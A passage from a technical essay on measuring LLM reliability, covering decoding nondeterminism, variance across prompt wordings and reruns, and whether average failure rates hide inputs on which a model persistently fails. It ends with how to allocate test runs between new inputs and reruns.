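With greedy decoding, a one-token answer that is right 60% of the time under sampling becomes right every time, as in Miller's true-or-false example. But for longer answers, an input with p = 0.6 can fail every time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most likely beginning always leads to a wrong answer, and the other two always lead to the right one. Sampling succeeds 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the most likely beginning and fails. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that this can happen when a model reasons at length, because greedy decoding may lock in early choices that don't reflect the broader distribution of its answers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also notes that a model can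 be repeatable and still be wrong.

In practice, greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable either. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum slightly affects the result, and that order depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one is chosen. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with one prompt on Qwen3-8B. Running the prompt in a batch of eight identical copies gave a different output from running it alone, starting at the 58th token. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same output as the prompt alone. A test on one prompt can't show how common the effect is.

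*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be deterministic for a given batch and still vary for a user, because the user can't control which batch a request joins. Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation, because the seed controls only the sampling. Other people's requests are in effect a hidden part of the input. If every remaining calculation is deterministic, a tester who could record and replay the whole batch would again find only success probabilities of 0 and 1.

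The remaining variation is small for short tasks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models with greedy decoding on 6,596 wordings of 902 school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the verdicts changed, about equally in both directions. The within-input variance is half the disagreement rate, so it was between 0.006 and 0.012. For a model that averaged 90%, this would be at most about an eighth of the total variance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) looked at whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request. A single run matched the overall verdict from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. (The single run is one of the five, which makes both figures slightly too high.)

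When a model runs the same prompt repeatedly, the text of its outputs varies more than their grades. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's outputs were distinct across repeated runs of the same prompt at temperature zero, compared with about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Many of those differences would not affect the grade.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that temperature zero did not reduce the spread of coding agents' scores. The length of the runs could explain much of the difference. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, predicts that the remaining variation will affect only the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. But a long run can contain many such near-ties. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, two 100-token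 answers would differ about 1% of the time, and two 20,000-token runs about 86% of the time. Similarly, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues that when sampling at higher temperatures, numerical differences hardly affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8, and that longer answers contain more such tokens.

Temperature zero is also not always available. As *M-GATE* notes, some reasoning models don't accept the setting.

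### Rewording a request

Two customers who want the same refund will rarely type the same sentence. Rewording lies between rerunning an identical prompt and moving on to a different request, and the variance formula can give it a level of its own. Let q be the success probability on one exact wording, and let m be the average of q over all the wordings people use for a request. Applying the law of total variance twice gives

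μ(1 − μ) = Var(m) + E[Var(q | request)] + E[q(1 − q)].

The three terms are the variance between requests, the average variance between wordings of the same request, and the average variance between reruns of the same wording. The wording term is part of the between-input variance if the tester counts each wording as a separate input, and part of the within-input variance if the tester counts the request as the input and draws a new wording for every run.

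Suppose an agent always succeeds on "Please refund order 1182" and always fails on "I want my money back for order 1182", and customers use the two sentences equally often. A tester who counts both sentences as the same input will measure a success probability of 0.5, and the failures will look random, even though they are fully predictable when each wording counts as a separate input. A customer who repeats the failing sentence will keep failing, but one who switches to the other wording will get the refund.

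Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measured how much models' answers vary across meanings, wordings and reruns. They took estimation questions on subjects such as personal finance and transport, and changed a key detail to create 12 versions of each question with different meanings. They then translated each version through several languages and back into English to get 10 wordings with the same meaning. Five LLaMA and Gemma models answered each wording 25 times. Differences in meaning accounted for about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models' answers, and reruns for most of the rest. In the three larger models, meaning accounted for about half, but these models were also more sensitive to wording. The shares describe numerical estimates with no single right answer, so they don't show how often rewording turns a success into a failure.

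In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight common benchmarks without changing the correct answers, then checked whether models answered correctly. The changes included typos, split words, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, an added persona, and paraphrases. They separated the variance in the results caused by differences between questions from the variance caused by different versions of the same question. The different versions accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

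These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. As they acknowledge, their method cannot separate the wording term from the rerun term. Model A succeeds 90% of the time on every prompt, so wording has no effect on it, but this method would attribute nearly all its variance to wording.

The shares also depend on which changes the test includes. The most harmful way of adding characters around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points on average across six benchmarks, while the most harmful paraphrase had no effect on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst typing or spacing change lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and the worst paraphrase by 0.4. To match real use, the shares would have to weight each kind of change by how often users make it.

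Messing got very different results. He tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using four prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

Romanou and colleagues break down the variance of single answers, while Messing breaks down the variance of the final average. Averaging over four prompts reduces the variance from wording effects on individual questions to a quarter, but leaves the differences between questions as large as before. Even if all of the 2.7% came from such effects, undoing the averaging would raise wording's share of the combined variance from questions and wordings to only about 12%, so something else must explain most of the gap.

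A likely explanation is the choice of prompts. Messing requires every prompt to keep the same task and answer format. He left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because the software cut off many of the responses for running too long. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share attributed to wording from 2.7% to 70%. The study's result therefore depends on whether that prompt counts as a careless rewording or a different task.

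The choice of judge can affect results more than the wording of the judge's instructions. In another test, Messing had three language models judge the safety of 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. A test with only one judge would miss both. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, although its effect differed between judges.

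### Simulated users

Agents that talk to a user raise a harder problem because the user's side of the conversation also changes. In ThinkingBox-Bench, the opening message is the same in every run, but GPT-5.4-mini generates the user's later replies at a temperature of 0.3. In one retail task, a simulated customer asks to upgrade a membership and may provide a name and email address if the agent asks, but the wording of those replies varies across the 20 runs. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark's success probabilities therefore describe how an agent handles a range of similar conversations.

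A tester cannot remove this variation by writing the replies in advance, because each reply has to fit what the agent has just asked. If the agent asks for an email address first in one run and asks about the order first in another, the same reply cannot answer both. The tester can keep only what the user wants and knows the same across runs.

This is a reasonable choice if real customers also vary how they phrase their replies. But a simulated user can also invent facts. An agent that acts on a made-up order number may fail a task it would otherwise have completed, and the failure will look like random variation in the agent's behavior.

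Li and colleagues checked how often this happens. They collected 15,000 conversations between the simulated user and 15 different models. In 5,843, the simulated user sent nothing after the opening message and so added no variation. In the rest, it sent 19,390 generated replies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 judged whether the earlier conversation and the information given to the simulated user supported each reply, and debated their disagreements. They flagged 6.3% of the replies as containing an unsupported claim that could affect the task, or a contradiction.

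Two people then reviewed 60 of the flagged replies without knowing the models' verdicts. One agreed with 32 of the flags and the other with 30. If the sample is typical, only about half of the flags were correct, or about 3% of all replies. The reviewers also found no problems in 60 unflagged replies, but that sample is too small to rule out problems in up to about 6% of unflagged replies, which would add more than 1,000 unsupported replies to the total.

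The rate of flagged replies also depended heavily on the agent. It was 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues did not have people check the rates for individual agents, so some of this difference may come from the judges. If the difference is real, some agents lead the simulated user to invent more facts, perhaps by asking for details it doesn't have. The same simulator would then be a harder test for some agents than for others.

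The simulator is also easier to deal with than many real customers because it has instructions to cooperate, keep to one goal and use only the facts it has. Li and colleagues did not test users who misremember details or change their minds, so an agent's success probability on the same request could be lower in actual use.

### Random and systematic failures in engineering

Safety engineers have long distinguished random failures from systematic ones. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time because the hardware has degraded (quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's course slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*). A worn-out relay is an example. Electropedia, the official vocabulary of the body behind the standard, uses the IEC 61508 definition in its entry *systematic failure*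 (2014). It defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors. A technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's entry *Random Failure*, adds that systematic failures occur with probability 1 when certain conditions are met. In the notation used for models, p(x) = 0 on inputs that meet those conditions.

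According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, the committees behind such standards decided to count only random failures when calculating failure rates, because a design change could fix a systematic failure permanently. A note in IEC 61508, quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Systematic and random error in systems*, gives another reason: engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but they cannot easily predict the events that lead to systematic ones.

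Software doesn't wear out, and a conventional program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time. Software engineers still assign failure probabilities to such programs, because nobody knows which input will arrive next. Their name for the demand profile is the operational profile. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the program fails on the next input:

probability of failure on demand = Σ w(x) f(x),

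where w(x) is the share of demand that is x, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. A program that fails on a tenth of its demand has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, exactly like Model B. For a language model, 1 − p(x) takes the place of f(x), and the sum becomes 1 − μ, the ordinary average failure rate.

With this approach, a tester can estimate the overall rate of systematic failures by drawing inputs from actual demand, even without knowing which inputs fail. But the estimate holds only while the demand profile and the system stay the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) likewise requires any claim about an AI system's reliability to define failure, state the operating conditions and rest on evidence from the exact configuration in use.

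A failure caused by sampling doesn't fit either definition in IEC 61508. It is not a random hardware failure, because nothing in the hardware has degraded. If the seed counts as part of the cause, the failure is deterministic, as the definition of a systematic failure requires. But the definition also says that only a change to the design or a similar factor can eliminate the failure, and at p = 0.9 a second attempt usually works. (The definition of a random hardware failure has gaps of its own. Morgan (2018), in the same mailing-list discussion, calls it incomplete and gives the example of stray photons changing a bit in a computer's memory.)

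### Which remedy works

A more practical test is whether trying again is likely to fix the failure. If so, it makes sense to treat the failure as random. If only a change to the system would fix it, the failure is systematic for practical purposes.

The table shows how the value of a retry depends on p. The last column assumes that the system retries until an automatic check accepts an answer, and that the check accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

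| Success probability p | Average attempts until a success | Attempts for a 99% chance of success | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 459 | 17% |
| 0 | never succeeds | never succeeds | 0% |

At p = 0.9, a checked retry solves most of the problem with few extra attempts. At p = 0.1, it can still work, but it takes ten attempts on average and needs a much better check. Almost a third of the answers that pass this check are wrong, because so many attempts fail. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 by improving the model or prompt would cut the average number of attempts from ten to about one.

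At p = 0, retrying only gives the check more opportunities to accept a wrong answer. Running several copies of the system has the same weakness. exida's *Systematic failure*, a glossary entry, warns that simple redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures, since identical copies share the same fault. For a model with mixed success probabilities, the chance that two independent runs on the same input both fail is

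E[(1 − p)²] = (1 − μ)² + Var(p).

With an average success rate of 0.9 and half of the variance between inputs, the probability that both fail is 0.055. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.01, less than a fifth of the true figure. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model, because recent experiments they cite found that such agents often failed together.

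Some failures that recur on every retry are easy to fix. If the wording causes the failure, the user can rephrase the request, or the developer can add a program that corrects typos and removes stray characters before the prompt reaches the model.

When neither retrying nor rewording works, the developer has to change the model, its instructions or its tools, or narrow the system's scope so that a person handles those requests. Engineers call this a repair, and Pan and colleagues include retraining a model or revising its policy under that term. They advise developers to document every such change and retest whatever it affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. The retest needs to include inputs that worked before, because a change that improves results on some inputs can worsen them on others, as the new instructions did for GPT-6 Astra in Peng and colleagues'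 experiment.

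## When an average failure rate is enough and when it is not

A company that is deciding whether to use a model will often set a limit, such as one failure per 100 requests, and approve the model if its average failure rate in testing is lower. This reasoning depends on four assumptions:

- Harm adds up, so twice as many failures do twice as much damage, whoever or whatever they fall on.
- Requests in actual use are fresh draws from the mix of inputs in the test.
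- It doesn't matter who bears the failures.
- A failure is no more serious on the inputs that the model often fails than on the others.

If all four are true, the average failure rate is enough to judge the system. If one is false, the size of the resulting mistake depends on how unevenly failures are spread across inputs.

### How many bad inputs an average allows

Let f(x) = 1 − p(x) be the probability of failure on input x, and let F = 1 − μ be the average failure rate. Suppose that a share s of requests are for inputs on which the model fails with probability t or more. These requests alone add at least s × t to the average, and the remaining requests cannot add less than zero. Therefore s × t ≤ F, or

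s ≤ F / t.

By Markov's inequality, if the average failure rate is 1%, at most 2% of requests can be for inputs that fail at least half the time, and at most 1% for inputs that always fail. The average alone gives no tighter limit, because a model that fails half the time on 2% of requests and never on the rest has an average failure rate of exactly 1%.

An average failure rate therefore rules out widespread persistent failure only when it is low. Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of its runs on ThinkingBox-Bench, so the inequality would allow persistent failures on up to 67% of tasks. Testing error also raises the limit. If the 1% comes from ten failures in 1,000 test runs, the true average could be as high as about 1.8% (at 95% confidence), and up to 3.7% of requests could then be for inputs that fail at least half the time.

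The limit also applies to the share of total requests, not the share of different kinds of request. Suppose ten common kinds make up 90% of demand and 10,000 rare kinds share the other 10% equally. The model could always fail on 1,000 of the rare kinds, about a tenth of all kinds, and still have an average failure rate of 1% if it never failed on the rest.

### Where the average is enough

Suppose an archive uses a model to write one caption for each of 12,000 photographs. The photographs resemble those in the test, and a clerk can correct any wrong caption with the same small effort. If the average failure rate is 1%, the archive should expect about 120 wrong captions, with a standard deviation of 11.

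These figures are the same whether the model has a 1% risk of failure on every photograph or always fails on one photograph in 100, just as one run per input could not distinguish Model A from Model B. In both cases, the number of failures in n independent uses has a binomial distribution with mean nF and variance nF(1 − F). Knowing which photographs cause trouble could help the archive reduce errors, but it doesn't need to know this to set its budget.

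This calculation is valid only if the photographs are drawn independently. If they arrive in albums and the model has trouble with one photographer's work, the errors will come in groups, and the total number of errors will vary more than predicted.

### The same form twelve times

Now suppose 1,000 customers each submit their own form once a month for a year, without changing it. The average failure rate is again 1%, so the company should expect 120 failures among the 12,000 submissions.

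Suppose 1,000 customers each submit their own form 12 times a year, unchanged each time, and the model's average failure rate is 1%. If every form carries the same risk, a customer has a 0.99^12 ≈ 0.886 chance of a year without a failure. About 114 customers have at least one failure, and about 107 of these have exactly one. If the model instead always fails on 1% of forms and never on the rest, about 10 customers have 12 failures each and the other 990 have none.

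Repetition also makes the company's yearly total less certain. To see by how much, take one customer who submits the same form m times, and count each failure as 1. Each outcome has variance F(1 − F). Two submissions of the same form share its failure probability, so their covariance is the between-input variance, which is the intraclass correlation (ICC) times F(1 − F). The variance of the customer's total includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

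Var(total) = mF(1 − F) + m(m − 1) × ICC × F(1 − F)

= mF(1 − F) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

If a customer sent m independently drawn inputs, the variance of their failure count would be mF(1 − F). Sending the same input m times multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, the same factor that applies when a benchmark runs each input several times. Customers are independent of one another, so their variances add, and the variance of the company's total failure count is multiplied by the same factor.

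| ICC | Customers with at least one failure | Failures per affected customer | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 1.1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 76 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 38 |

(The customer counts in the two middle rows assume that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution.)

With an ICC of 1, the company has about a 5% chance of more than 180 failures in a year, because just 16 customers with bad forms would exceed that number. With an ICC of 0, the chance is practically zero. A company that uses the average and the binomial formula to plan its support staffing could be badly understaffed.

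Real failure counts can show this extra variation. Pan and colleagues analysed monthly counts of disengagements, the times a car left autonomous mode, reported by companies that tested self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. After adjusting for mileage and a steady trend, the variance of the monthly counts was about 2.0 times what independent events would produce for Waymo and 3.0 times for Pony AI, but only about 1.1 times for Cruise and Zoox. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. This decline was close to statistically significant with the usual standard error, but well within the range of chance after correcting for the extra variance. Repeated difficult situations could explain the extra variance, but so could months with unusual weather or new software, and the monthly counts don't separate these causes.

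### Whether harm adds up

In the customer example, the total harm depends only on the average if each customer's harm is proportional to their number of failures, which is often not the case. Suppose the form is a monthly claim for housing support. A customer who misses one payment may be able to borrow or use savings, but one who misses twelve could lose their home. Ten people who each miss twelve payments are then much worse off than 114 people who mostly miss one.

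Failures can also do less harm when they are concentrated on fewer people. If a failure publishes a customer's medical history, the first of that customer's twelve failures does nearly all the damage, so it is better for the failures to fall on 10 people than on 114. To compare the two models, the company needs to know how many failures each customer will have and how the harm grows with that number.

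### Who bears the failures

Even if harm adds up, a 1% average failure rate doesn't match any customer's experience when the failures are fully concentrated. Out of 1,000 customers, 10 would have the service fail every time and the rest would never see a failure. If each customer has a right to the service, the average doesn't show that the company is meeting its obligations to all of them.

Nobody knows beforehand whose form will fail, so each customer can expect 0.12 failures over the year in either case. This is a reasonable defense of the average for a single submission but a weaker one for a year of them, because by the second or third month the company could know who the ten customers are, and continuing unchanged would be a decision to keep failing them.

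The inputs that a model fails on may have something in common, such as a foreign address or a name with an apostrophe. If a group of such inputs makes up 5% of requests, its failure rate can reach 20% without pushing the overall average above 1%. If the group makes up 1% or less, the model can fail on every request in it and the average can still stay within 1%. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on the worst-served group is often far from the average, and that standard industry leaderboards rarely publish such figures.

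### When demand changes

Let w(x) be the share of requests for input x during testing and w′(x) its share later. The average failure rate changes by

F′ − F = Σ (w′(x) − w(x)) f(x).

If the failure rate f(x) is the same for every input, changing the mix of inputs doesn't change the average, because the shares in each mix add up to 1. Model A has the same failure rate on every input, so its average is the same on any mix, while Model B's average rises when the inputs it always fails on become more common.

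If no input becomes more than c times as common as it was in the test, the average failure rate cannot exceed c times its tested value. A model with fully concentrated failures reaches this limit when all its failing inputs become c times as common. The limit does not apply when inputs that were missing from the test appear, because their frequency in the test was zero.

Results on the business tasks of Li and colleagues show how large these effects can be. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.6% of runs on retail tasks but only 8.3% on car-insurance tasks. A company with 80% retail and 20% insurance requests would see an average success rate of about 57%. If the proportions reversed, the rate would drop to about 20%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.3% and 62.7% on the same two domains, so the same reversal would lower its average only from about 74% to 65%. (Both calculations assume that the mix of tasks within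 each domain stays the same.)

The system's failures can also change demand. Suppose 1,000 customers each make one request, and anyone whose request fails retries up to three times. If every attempt by the same 10 customers fails, they produce 40 failures in 1,030 attempts, or 3.9%. If every attempt instead has a 1% chance of failing, nearly all the first retries succeed, and the failure rate stays at about 1%. The 10 customers in the first case may later leave, and the failure rate would then fall to zero even though the model had not improved.

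### When the most serious cases fail most often

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Let h(x) be the harm from a failure on input x. The expected harm per request is

E[f(x)h(x)] = F × E[h(x)] + Cov(f(x), h(x)).

The fourth assumption amounts to setting the covariance to zero. Suppose a failure does 100 units of harm on one request in 100 and 1 unit on all the others. With a 1% risk on every request, the expected harm is about 0.02 units per request. If all the failures fall on the serious requests, the expected harm is 1 unit per request, about 50 times as much, even though the average failure rate is the same.

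*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) documented this problem in a model that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUROC was 0.87, meaning an X-ray with a pneumothorax had an 87% chance of receiving a higher score than one without. A radiologist who read the missed cases noticed that many of them had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

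The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set according to whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had one, so the average mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. (If all three figures used the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be about 0.91 instead of 0.87. They probably come from slightly different comparisons, but this hardly affects the gap between the two groups.)

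A hip-fracture model in the same study had an overall AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, missing about 12. It found only 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thighbone, so about 7 of the 12 missed fractures came from an eighth of the cases.

Poor performance on a subset is not always dangerous. On X-rays of bones and joints, a third model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the gap matters to patients, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. The covariance between failure and harm can be positive or negative, and a subset's failure rate is not enough to determine the sign.

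Pan and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate by the average severity of failures as a simple measure of risk. This avoids the error if the severity estimate is good, but they also warn that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs $1 million and the rest cost $10 each. The true average is about $1,010 per failure, but a tester who sees 120 failures has an 89% chance of missing the expensive kind and estimating $10.

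An average that weights failures by severity also depends on the weights chosen. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations of an agent's constraints at 0.25 if they are minor, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if severe. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one with severe violations in 1%. Many buyers would not consider the two equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average because they don't want good results elsewhere to compensate for rare but catastrophic harm.

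### Near-perfect averages in language models

Language models can also fail rarely on average but very unevenly across inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They ran three fairly small models many times on each version and took a majority vote among the answers. Most of the error rates they estimated were between 0.01% and 0.1%.

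In one template, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. When that fraction was 2/7, gpt-oss-20b often calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The fraction 2/7 accounted for 82% of the model's errors on the template. On two other templates, a single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's. These are the most striking examples. Kim and colleagues measured concentration on a scale where 0 means that errors are spread evenly over a parameter's values. The highest figure for each combination of model and template ranged from 0.21 to 0.98.

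Taking more votes made the errors more concentrated, because a majority vote corrects occasional mistakes and keeps those that most runs share. With many votes, the error rate is roughly the fraction of problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong.

A value can account for most of a model's errors and still rarely cause one. If the overall error rate were 0.1%, and the one problem in 20 that used the fraction 2/7 accounted for 80% of the errors, the model would get only about 1.6% of those problems wrong. Users who repeatedly met this fraction would have 16 times the average risk but would still usually get the right answer. A tester would have to look at individual problems to tell whether the model fails persistently on some of them.

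Models that grade other models can have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a judge that passed its overall test on 485 tasks, with averages above 0.8 across six task types. On tasks about following precise instructions, it chose the benchmark's preferred answer in only 58 of 154 comparisons and was neutral in 91. The exact rate is uncertain because these figures have no confidence intervals and each task contributed two related comparisons. Still, a developer who used this judge mainly to check precise instructions would find it far less useful than its overall result suggests.

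### Whether concentrated failures are easier to manage

Rabanser and colleagues argue that concentrated failures are preferable when two agents have the same accuracy. If an agent always fails on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, developers can debug those tasks or keep the agent away from them. They can do neither if it fails on different tasks each time. In the customer example, a company that recognised the ten bad forms could have a person process them, which would prevent all 120 failures. If every form had a 1% risk instead, there would be no such group to hand over.

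The argument depends on the failing inputs being identifiable. Somebody has to notice the failures and then find a feature that marks similar inputs before the model acts on them. The fraction 2/7 is an ideal case because a simple program can detect it and send the problem to a calculator. An identical form that returns every month is also ideal, because the company only needs a list of the forms that fail.

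The missing chest drain is much less useful as a warning sign. Most patients without a pneumothorax don't have a drain either, so a hospital that sent a radiologist every X-ray without a drain would send nearly all its X-rays. The presence of a drain separates good results from bad ones only among patients who have a pneumothorax, and the hospital doesn't know in advance who they are.

Often the records contain no useful feature. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the patient and scanner data that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Grouping images by the model's internal representation may not help, because training tends to make the representation insensitive to this kind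 of variation.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on Qwen 2.5 7B, first 5 times each and then 150 times each in a separate test. The share of unsafe responses went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of the prompts that 150 runs showed could fail. For language models, the wording of a prompt can give a partial warning that the prompt may fail.

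The failures were concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had carried the same 7.5% risk, about 1,840 would have failed at least once in five runs. Of the 4,923 prompts that had no failures in those five runs, 16.0% failed in the longer test. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which of them would fail, using the prompts' wording and meaning. Of the tenth it ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed.

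That is a useful improvement on guessing, but it is not enough to prevent failures reliably. If a developer blocked the riskiest tenth of prompts, 13.3% of the remaining prompts would still fail at least once in 150 runs. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, blocking the riskiest tenth would only lower the share of prompts that fail at least once from 3.8% to 3.4%. Most of these failing prompts fail rarely, which makes them harder to identify than prompts that fail persistently.

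Some of the prompts counted as failing may never produce an unsafe response. A language model graded the responses, and when one of the researchers checked 200 of them, 19% of those the grader had marked unsafe were acceptable. Over 150 runs per prompt, even a grader that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would flag about 14% of prompts at least once when all their responses were safe.

When a developer finds the failing inputs, fixing those failures can cause new ones on other inputs. Milletarì and Kundu analysed Qwen3.8-27B after further training, and its observed success rate had fallen on some tasks in every business domain. Sending the failing inputs to a person avoids this risk, but it takes staff time for as long as those requests keep arriving.

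Scattered failures are also easier to manage than the argument suggests. A checked retry or a majority vote can correct many of them without anyone having to predict which run will fail. Nobody can predict which customer will be affected next month, but the yearly total is much easier to predict than when failures are concentrated. In the customer example, it would usually be between about 100 and 140, so the company could hire enough people to correct the errors.

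This works only if those people see the errors before the errors cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. If failures are concentrated on certain inputs, the reviewer could check only the inputs known to be risky and let the agent handle the rest, provided that nearly all the risky inputs are known.

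## Testing for inputs on which a model usually fails

With a fixed number of runs, a tester can try many different inputs or rerun a few inputs many times. Trying new inputs shows what share of the inputs users send lead to failures, while rerunning an input shows whether a failure on it will happen again. A tester needs to do both to find the inputs on which a model usually fails.

### What new inputs and reruns each contribute

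Suppose a tester draws requests at random from actual demand, runs each one once and sees no failures. If the average failure rate were 1%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. So after 299 runs without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 1%, regardless of how the success probabilities vary across inputs. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 473 inputs to reach the same conclusion.

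Suppose a tester runs a model 30 times on each of 10 randomly drawn inputs. If the model always fails on 10% of inputs and always succeeds on the rest, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the 10 inputs is from the failing group, in which case all 300 runs succeed. Running 299 different inputs once each takes about the same effort, and the chance of missing the group is practically zero.

A single run gives very little information about any one input, though. A request that passes once could have a success probability of 0.3, whereas thirty successes in a row would put that probability above 0.90 at 95% confidence. If a request fails its only run, the tester cannot tell whether retrying is enough or the underlying problem needs fixing.

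### How many runs per input

If the aim is a precise average, there is a formula for dividing the budget. Say that finding and checking a new input costs as much as c runs. An input with N runs then costs c + N, and a budget of B pays for B/(c + N) inputs. Putting this number of inputs into the formula for the variance of a benchmark average gives

variance = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/N) × (c + N) / B.

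Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on N: N × Var(p), which grows with N, and c × E[p(1 − p)]/N, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

N = √(c × within-input variance / between-input variance).

If new inputs are free, the formula gives zero, and the tester should run each input once. Suppose a new business task costs as much as 20 runs. Kimi-K3 has slightly more variance within inputs than between them (its intraclass correlation is 0.47), so it should get about five runs per task. GPT-6 Astra, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85, should get two. Compared with one run per task on the same budget, this would cut the variance of Kimi-K3's average by 31% and that of GPT-6 Astra's by only 3%.

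The tester needs to know the two variances before the test, which usually means running a small pilot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar optimum for models that grade other models, which also depends on initially unknown variances. Messing first piloted 30 multiple-choice questions. Most of the variance came from differences between questions, so his plan used the other 170 questions before adding new prompt wordings. A tester who only adds questions gets no further improvement once the questions run out.

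In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) split a budget between new tasks and repeats, and used disagreements between repeats to limit the estimation error. They tested the method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. For 15 of the 16 configurations, their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

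All these methods are designed to estimate an average precisely. A tester looking for persistent failures (inputs with a success probability below 0.5) should allocate the reruns differently.

### Rerunning the failures

A simple plan is to run many inputs once and then rerun those that failed. Suppose that a model always fails on 1% of inputs and fails 1% of the time on the rest. For 10,000 inputs, the expected results are:

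| | Inputs | Fail the first run | Fail again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fail 1% of the time | 9,900 | 99 | 1 |

After one failure, the chance that an input is one that always fails is 100/199, or about 50%. After a second failure, it is about 100/101, or 99%. Running every input once and rerunning only those that failed finds all 100 always-failing inputs in about 10,200 runs, whereas running every input twice would take 20,000.

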